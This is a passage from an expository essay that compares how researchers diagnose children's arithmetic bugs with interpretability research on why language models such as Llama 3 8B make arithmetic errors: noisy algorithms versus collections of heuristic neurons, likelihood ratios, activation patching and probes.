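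The prior probabilities in the Bayes decision rule can correct for this. Suppose a researcher gives a probability of one half to the solver having the correct procedure and divides the other half equally among 104 single bugs. Each bug then starts at odds of 1 to 104 against the correct procedure. A ratio of 40 is too small to overcome those odds, but the ratio of 400,000 from the matching values puts Smaller-From-Larger ahead by about 3,800 to 1.

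Another remedy is to exclude implausible procedures before looking at the answers. Brown and VanLehn wanted their theory to generate every known bug but no "star-bugs", procedures so absurd that experts agree no pupil would use them. Tatsuoka chose 39 rules for fraction subtraction by analysing which skills each problem needs and where adding a skill made success much less likely.

A library can also be too small. VanLehn warns that if a pupil has a bug the library lacks, the program may fit the answers with a combination of other bugs and get the diagnosis completely wrong. Adding bugs that Brown and VanLehn's theory had predicted gave a much better fit for some pupils.

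Programs can avoid a fixed library of bugs by assembling them from parts. One such program, ACM, built each bug from a condition and an action. With 20 possible features for the condition and 10 actions, it could form about ten million bugs, and VanLehn notes that choosing among so many needs much more data. *Automatic Diagnosis of Students’ Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* (Feldman, Cho and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that likewise infers from pupils' answers how they have wrongly combined basic skills, so it can find misconceptions that nobody has listed. That flexibility matters for neural networks, whose faulty procedures may not resemble children's, but it also creates more chances to match noise.

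### Problems on which the candidates disagree

More answers help only if they come from problems on which the candidate procedures give different results. When seventh and eighth graders subtract mixed numbers such as 4 1/8 − 1 3/8, they have to take 1 from the 4 and add it to the fraction as 8/8. According to Tatsuoka, 2.8% of the pupils always added 10 to the numerator instead. They would turn 4 1/8 into 3 11/8 and get 3 instead of 2 6/8. On 4 1/10 − 1 3/10 the same procedure gives the right answer, because 1 equals 10/10. A test with only tenths could not reveal this bug, however many problems it contained.

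Different bugs can also give the same wrong answer. For 61 − 26, Smaller-From-Larger and borrowing without reducing the next column both give 45. This happens whenever the units digits differ by 5, as they do in one in nine digit pairs that need borrowing. A researcher who wants to tell these bugs apart should avoid such problems.

A version of Debuggy called IDebuggy chose its problems during the test. It kept a list of the diagnoses that still fitted the pupil's answers and tried to construct a problem for which each diagnosis predicted a different answer. If it couldn't find one within a time limit, it used the best problem it had found. VanLehn reports that IDebuggy could reach an accurate diagnosis with far fewer problems than a fixed test. Researchers can use the same strategy with a network and repeat it thousands of times, so that a few slips on the decisive problems matter little.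 On a random test, by contrast, a rare trigger may occur in only one or two problems, where a single slip can reverse the diagnosis.

### Checking the fit on new problems

Testing on new problems protects against both loose slip rates and large libraries, provided the researcher fixes the procedure and the slip rate before seeing the answers. If a pair of bugs matched a pupil's first test only because the pupil's slips fell in the right places, then on a second test the pupil will probably solve most of the problems that the bugs get wrong. With a slip rate of 0.05, each of those correct answers reduces the odds of the pair against the correct procedure by a factor of 19.

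The two-day experiment with matched problems shows how often a diagnosis from the first day holds on the second. Of the 67 pupils, 32 had the correct procedure on both days and only 3 had stable bugs. In both groups, the pupils' work differed between the days only in their slips. Another 12 pupils got stuck in the same places on both days but got past them in different ways, a pattern known as bug migration. A bug that fits the first test but not the second is therefore not necessarily a chance match.

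Researchers can also compare likelihoods for language models. Baeumel and colleagues' addition tests already showed that Mistral-7B uses some information about the units when it writes the hundreds digit, and a likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. One candidate is correct addition with a constant slip rate in columns whose digits add up to 9. The other ignores the units and writes a carry in a fixed share of those columns. Each candidate has one fitted number. If the errors are independent, the two sets of 100 sums whose tens digits add up to 9 favour correct addition with slips by about 19 billion to 1. The ratio compares only these two candidates, so other faulty procedures remain possible.

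## Collections of heuristics that look like a noisy algorithm

Likelihood ratios can only compare explanations that make definite predictions. Smaller-From-Larger predicts 46 for 63 − 29, and a noisy algorithm predicts how often each step goes wrong. "A collection of heuristics" predicts nothing until someone lists the rules and their strengths, so a researcher who has only the errors can't easily exclude it. Nikankin and colleagues found some of these rules by examining the internals of the language model Llama 3 8B. Their findings suggest that a collection of heuristics could make errors that look like slips.

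### Heuristic neurons in Llama 3

Nikankin and colleagues chose arithmetic problems with two numbers from 0 to 300 whose answers Llama 3 writes as a single token. Using activation patching, they found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation sign to the last position, where the neurons in layers 16 and above build up the answer. Each of these neurons, when active, raises or lowers the scores of particular answers in fixed proportions.

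The researchers patched these neurons one at a time to find the important ones. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for arithmetic when the researchers held all the others at their average activation. Plotting a neuron's activation for every pair of numbers often revealed a simple pattern. One neuron responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, to results with a 5 in the tens place, or to two equal numbers. A program that compared the neurons with a list of such rules found a match for 91% of the important ones.

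Switching off all the neurons that follow one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less, so the neurons contribute to the answers roughly as their patterns suggest.

This evidence explains the model's successes better than its errors. Nikankin and colleagues searched for important neurons using only problems that the model got right. They also judged the reduced network by how close the right answer's score came to the highest score. The reduced network reached 96% of the full model's performance on this measure, but a network still answers wrongly when the right answer's score is just below the highest. Llama 3 8B gets 97% of additions right, and its few errors could easily depend on small differences that the reduced network does not reproduce.

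### Why some problems failed

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, so a shortage of heuristics did not explain the errors. They then added up how much the heuristic neurons raised the right answer's score, taking into account how active each neuron was. This total was slightly lower for the failing problems, so they concluded that the heuristics had promoted the right answer too weakly.

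The difference was small, and so were the samples. The model also got 8% of divisions wrong but only 3% of additions, so unless the samples contained the same mix of operations, they may differ for reasons unrelated to individual failures. More fundamentally, the model picks the answer with the highest score, and the total for the right answer doesn't show how high the other answers scored. Perhaps more neurons apply to the failing problems because some of them favour a wrong answer. For 226 − 68 = 158, the answer 168 also lies between 150 and 180, is even and ends in 8, so many rules that support 158 also support 168.

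### How a narrow shortfall can look like a slip

These findings suggest an argument for why a collection of heuristics might be mistaken for a noisy algorithm.

1. Many heuristics each add a little to the scores of possible answers, and the answer with the highest total wins.
2. The network fails when the right answer's total falls just short of a rival's.
3. No simple feature of the problem marks the cases in which this happens.
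4. The errors are therefore scattered across problems, as slips would be.

Let D be the right answer's lead over its closest rival, and let cᵢ be the amount that rule i adds to this lead:

D = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ

The network makes an error when D is negative. If the contributions vary more or less independently from problem to problem, D roughly follows a normal distribution. Suppose each of 100 rules adds 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Then D has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, and it is negative on 2.3% of problems.

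If one of the rules adds 1 more when the answer is even than when it is odd, the error rate is 2.0% for even answers and 2.6% for odd ones. A researcher would need about 12,000 problems of each kind to detect this difference reliably. Every rule produces a pattern like this in the errors, but each pattern is so faint that researchers in most studies would mistake the errors for slips.

Llama 3 fits this picture only in part. Transformers add the outputs of their layers, but many of the heuristic neurons respond to just one of the two numbers and pass information on to later neurons, so their effects need not add up. Some groups of neurons also contribute a great deal. In the normal model, a drop in accuracy from 95% to 66% means that the neurons for one rule supplied a lead of about 1.2 standard deviations. If such a group failed to respond to a problem it should cover, the error rate in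 the example would rise from 2.3% to 21%.

Nikankin and colleagues found rules that miss some of the problems they should cover. If the missed problems share a feature, such as a result just above 150, that feature would predict errors. Their failure analysis compared neurons, not features of the problems, so it remains open whether a simple feature predicts Llama 3's errors.

It is also uncertain whether the right answer usually scores only slightly below the wrong one. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, wrote the same calculations as bare arithmetic, Python code and word problems, and identified heuristic neurons that Llama 3 8B uses for all three. When the model solved a calculation in one form but failed in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer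 repaired over 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of failed multiplications, while copying randomly chosen neurons repaired almost none.

The failed runs therefore had working neurons, and Naganna and colleagues conclude that these neurons were merely in the wrong state. But by the end of a successful run, the state of these neurons contains much of the answer, so copying it into a failed run could repair a large error as well as a small one, whatever its cause.

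The same experiment offers better evidence that such errors can look like slips. Llama 3 8B got 75% of 2,520 multiplications right when they were written as bare arithmetic and 97% when they were written as Python code. Many errors disappeared when only the wording changed, as one would also expect if a sound procedure had glitched. If Llama 3 relies on heuristics, rewording a problem can't separate its errors from slips.

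### Differences that could remain

Comparing a network's accuracy on common and rare training problems might distinguish a collection of heuristics from a noisy algorithm. A network can only learn a rule about whole numbers, rather than their individual digits, from examples containing those numbers, so a collection of such rules should do worse on rare problems. Column addition uses the same steps for 25 + 50 as for 20 + 55, because swapping the units digits leaves the same digits in each column and the same answer. If a network does better on whichever version is more common in its training data, it is responding to more than the digits in each column.

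Even if Llama 3 made more errors on numbers that were rare in its training data, it could still be running a noisy algorithm, because a network could add correctly but read rare numbers less reliably. Similarly, GPT-4's bias toward familiar words changed its final answers to the shift cipher even when it had decoded the letters equally well. Nikankin and colleagues did not measure how Llama 3's errors depend on training frequency.

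Heuristics and an algorithm may also differ in how well they work beyond the range of the training examples. A rule for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with 4,160, while an algorithm should still work. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Physics of Language Models* with a small language model that they trained from scratch on invented school mathematics problems. Each problem describes how some quantities, such as the number of backpacks in a classroom, depend on others, and asks for one of them. The solution calculates the necessary quantities one by one. The arithmetic is easy because numbers start again from 0 after 22, so the hard part is choosing what to calculate next.

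The model learned from solutions with up to 21 operations and still solved most problems that needed 32, but its errors increased quickly as problems got longer. Out of 4,096 problems of each length, the number in which the model's first error was starting on the wrong quantity rose from 224 at 28 operations to 671 at 32. A constant error rate per operation would have raised the number to only about 260. As with the accuracy cliffs in repetitive tasks, either explanation could account for this increase.

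The third possible difference is whether accuracy follows the steps of the supposed algorithm. Llama 3's rules for ranges and remainders do not work column by column, so it is not obvious why each extra column or carry would lower accuracy by a fixed factor. But heuristics can also apply to one digit at a time, and if each digit's rules fail independently at a constant rate, accuracy falls with length exactly as it does with independent slips.

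### A case in which the differences disappear

A hypothetical network adds using 200 rules, one for each combination of two digits with or without an incoming carry. For example, the rule for 7 plus 8 with an incoming carry is to write 6 and carry 1. The network uses the same rules in every column and passes the carry to the next. Several neurons support each rule, and their total occasionally falls short because of interference from the rest of the text.

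Each rule covers only one combination in 200, but together the rules make up the column method. A pupil who has memorised the sums of single digits adds in much the same way. The network can add numbers of any length, its accuracy falls with each step, and how often a whole number appeared in training makes no difference. A noisy algorithm with the same interference would make exactly the same errors, because "noisy algorithm" and "collection of heuristics" describe the same computation here.

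Any difference between the two descriptions must therefore lie in how the network's rules are organised, not in whether they are narrow. It depends on whether the network reuses the rules in every column and whether the result of one becomes the input to the next. Researchers can still rule out particular collections of heuristics by testing. Ye and colleagues calculated that their harder problems have at least 90 trillion solution templates. They tested a model with about 100 million weights on templates it had not seen in training, so it cannot have memorised a template for every problem. It could still use a smaller set of more general rules, but the more kinds of new problem the set has to cover, the more the model must reuse its rules and the more it resembles an algorithm.

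Llama 3 may be closer to this imaginary case than the name "bag of heuristics" suggests. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons in the same 8B model that respond to the digits in a single column. While the model was solving 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activations of the units neurons with those from 261 + 512 = 773. The answer became 573, which has the units digit of 773 and the tens and hundreds digits of 578. Such replacements changed only the intended digit in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

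A rule about whole numbers can also be part of such a digit mechanism. For example, one neuron that favours results from 900 to 999 detects a 9 in the hundreds place, and Baeumel and colleagues found it among the hundreds neurons. They also found a neuron for even results among the units neurons. However, this comparison was small and exploratory, and their selection was loose. The neurons for the three columns made up about 60% of a layer, compared with 1.5% for Nikankin and colleagues.

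Experiments with carries suggest that the model does not simply use the column method taught in school. Inserting the units activations from 347 + 415 into 347 + 231 made the units sum 12, so the column method would give 582. The answer whose probability rose most was 572, which has the new units digit but no carry. The model must determine the carry somewhere else. Correct answers alone could not have revealed this, because the model's method and the column method give different answers only after an intervention that no ordinary problem produces.

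### Probes that foretell errors

Internal evidence can also show when an error begins. Ye and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations at the end of a problem, before it had written any of its solution, to read whether each quantity was needed for the answer. When the researchers replaced a problem's original question with a new one, the probes misclassified 2–10% of all quantities. But when the model later included an unnecessary quantity in an otherwise correct solution, the probe had already marked it as necessary in 51–83% of cases, depending on the kind of problem.

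For solutions that were actually wrong, the warning came later, just before the model began its first wrong step. In about half of these cases, a probe wrongly marked the quantity the model was about to calculate as both necessary and ready to calculate. Over all quantities, the same probe was wrong only about 1–2% of the time.

Ye and colleagues call these mistakes systematic because they do not come from random sampling. That makes them repeatable, like the flip-flop glitches, but does not show that they come from a bug, since a planning step that sometimes misfires would leave the same early sign. The percentages also cover only known errors, so judging how well the probe predicts errors would require knowing how often it marks an unnecessary quantity as necessary and the model leaves it out anyway.

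Later studies looked for similar signals in larger models. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) used a model's activations before the first word of its written reasoning to predict whether that reasoning would succeed. On all six datasets, this worked better than a separate classifier given only the text of the problem.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, measured how well probes predict a model's successes and failures as the amount of reasoning changes. They used AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 means guessing. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics problems, AUROC fell from 0.78 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.64 at the highest, while the share of correct answers rose from 87% to 92%.

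With more reasoning, the remaining errors may depend more on what happens during the reasoning. But a more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so much of the information may be present in a form that a linear probe can't read. A successful prediction doesn't favour either explanation. A noisy algorithm is more likely to fail on a problem with more steps, and a collection of heuristics is more likely to fail on a problem that few rules cover, so a probe could learn to detect either kind of problem.

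### Correct values that do not reach the output

A network can also hold the right answer and still give a wrong one. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, studied this with a memory task in which a prompt assigns one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, with filler text after each, and then asks for KEY1. With 256 tokens of filler, the language model Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 20% of the time. In most of its errors, it gave another of the roughly 50 possible words. On those errors, a linear probe in the last layer recovered the right word 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing.

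The probe's success rate fell to 39% when the filler was doubled. In a harder version, which assigned several words to the same key and asked for the first, the same doubling reduced the rate from 35% to 12%. So at longer distances the right value was often lost, or at least much harder to read. The task tests only the recall of a word stated in the prompt, and arithmetic errors may arise differently.

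Karim and colleagues found that wrong answers often came from a preference for recent words. When they copied activations from successful runs into failed ones, late attention layers tended to restore the right word, while the other late components tended to push the model towards a wrong one. A correct lookup and a simple rule that favours recent words seem to compete for the output. The resulting error can be described either as a slip in the lookup or as the effect of the heuristic that overrode it.

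Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found that a model can represent correct values internally even when it gives a wrong sum. They used three-digit additions, half of which Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, got right. Probes read the correct first digit of the sum more than 90% of the time, so they must have been right on at least 80% of the additions that the model got wrong, even if they were perfect on the others.

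A probe could find the right sum by doing the addition itself. To check for this, Sun and colleagues showed that probes could read the digits of both numbers at layer 5 with 88–100% accuracy, but could not read the sum well until much later layers. They think the probes most likely sharpen partial, noisy information about the answer that the model doesn't fully use. That would fit a wrong answer narrowly outscoring the right one, but it would fit a sound calculation with a noisy last step equally well.

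Reading the intermediate quantities of a supposed algorithm gives more specific evidence. Wen and colleagues trained one probe on Qwen3-4B to read the last digit of each column's total before any carry is added, and another to read the carry potential. Using both readings to correct the model's digits gave 86.7% accuracy. Replacing the first reading with the true column digit raised this to 90.5%, and replacing the second with the true carry raised it to 96.0%.

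The carry therefore seems to be the weaker of the two quantities, which agrees with the model's frequent off-by-one errors. A noisy algorithm with one unreliable step would produce this result, unlike a collection of rules that never calculates a carry. But the accuracies depend on the probes as well as the model, and the carry may just be harder to read. An experiment could check this by replacing only the carry inside the network with its true value and counting how many wrong digits become right.
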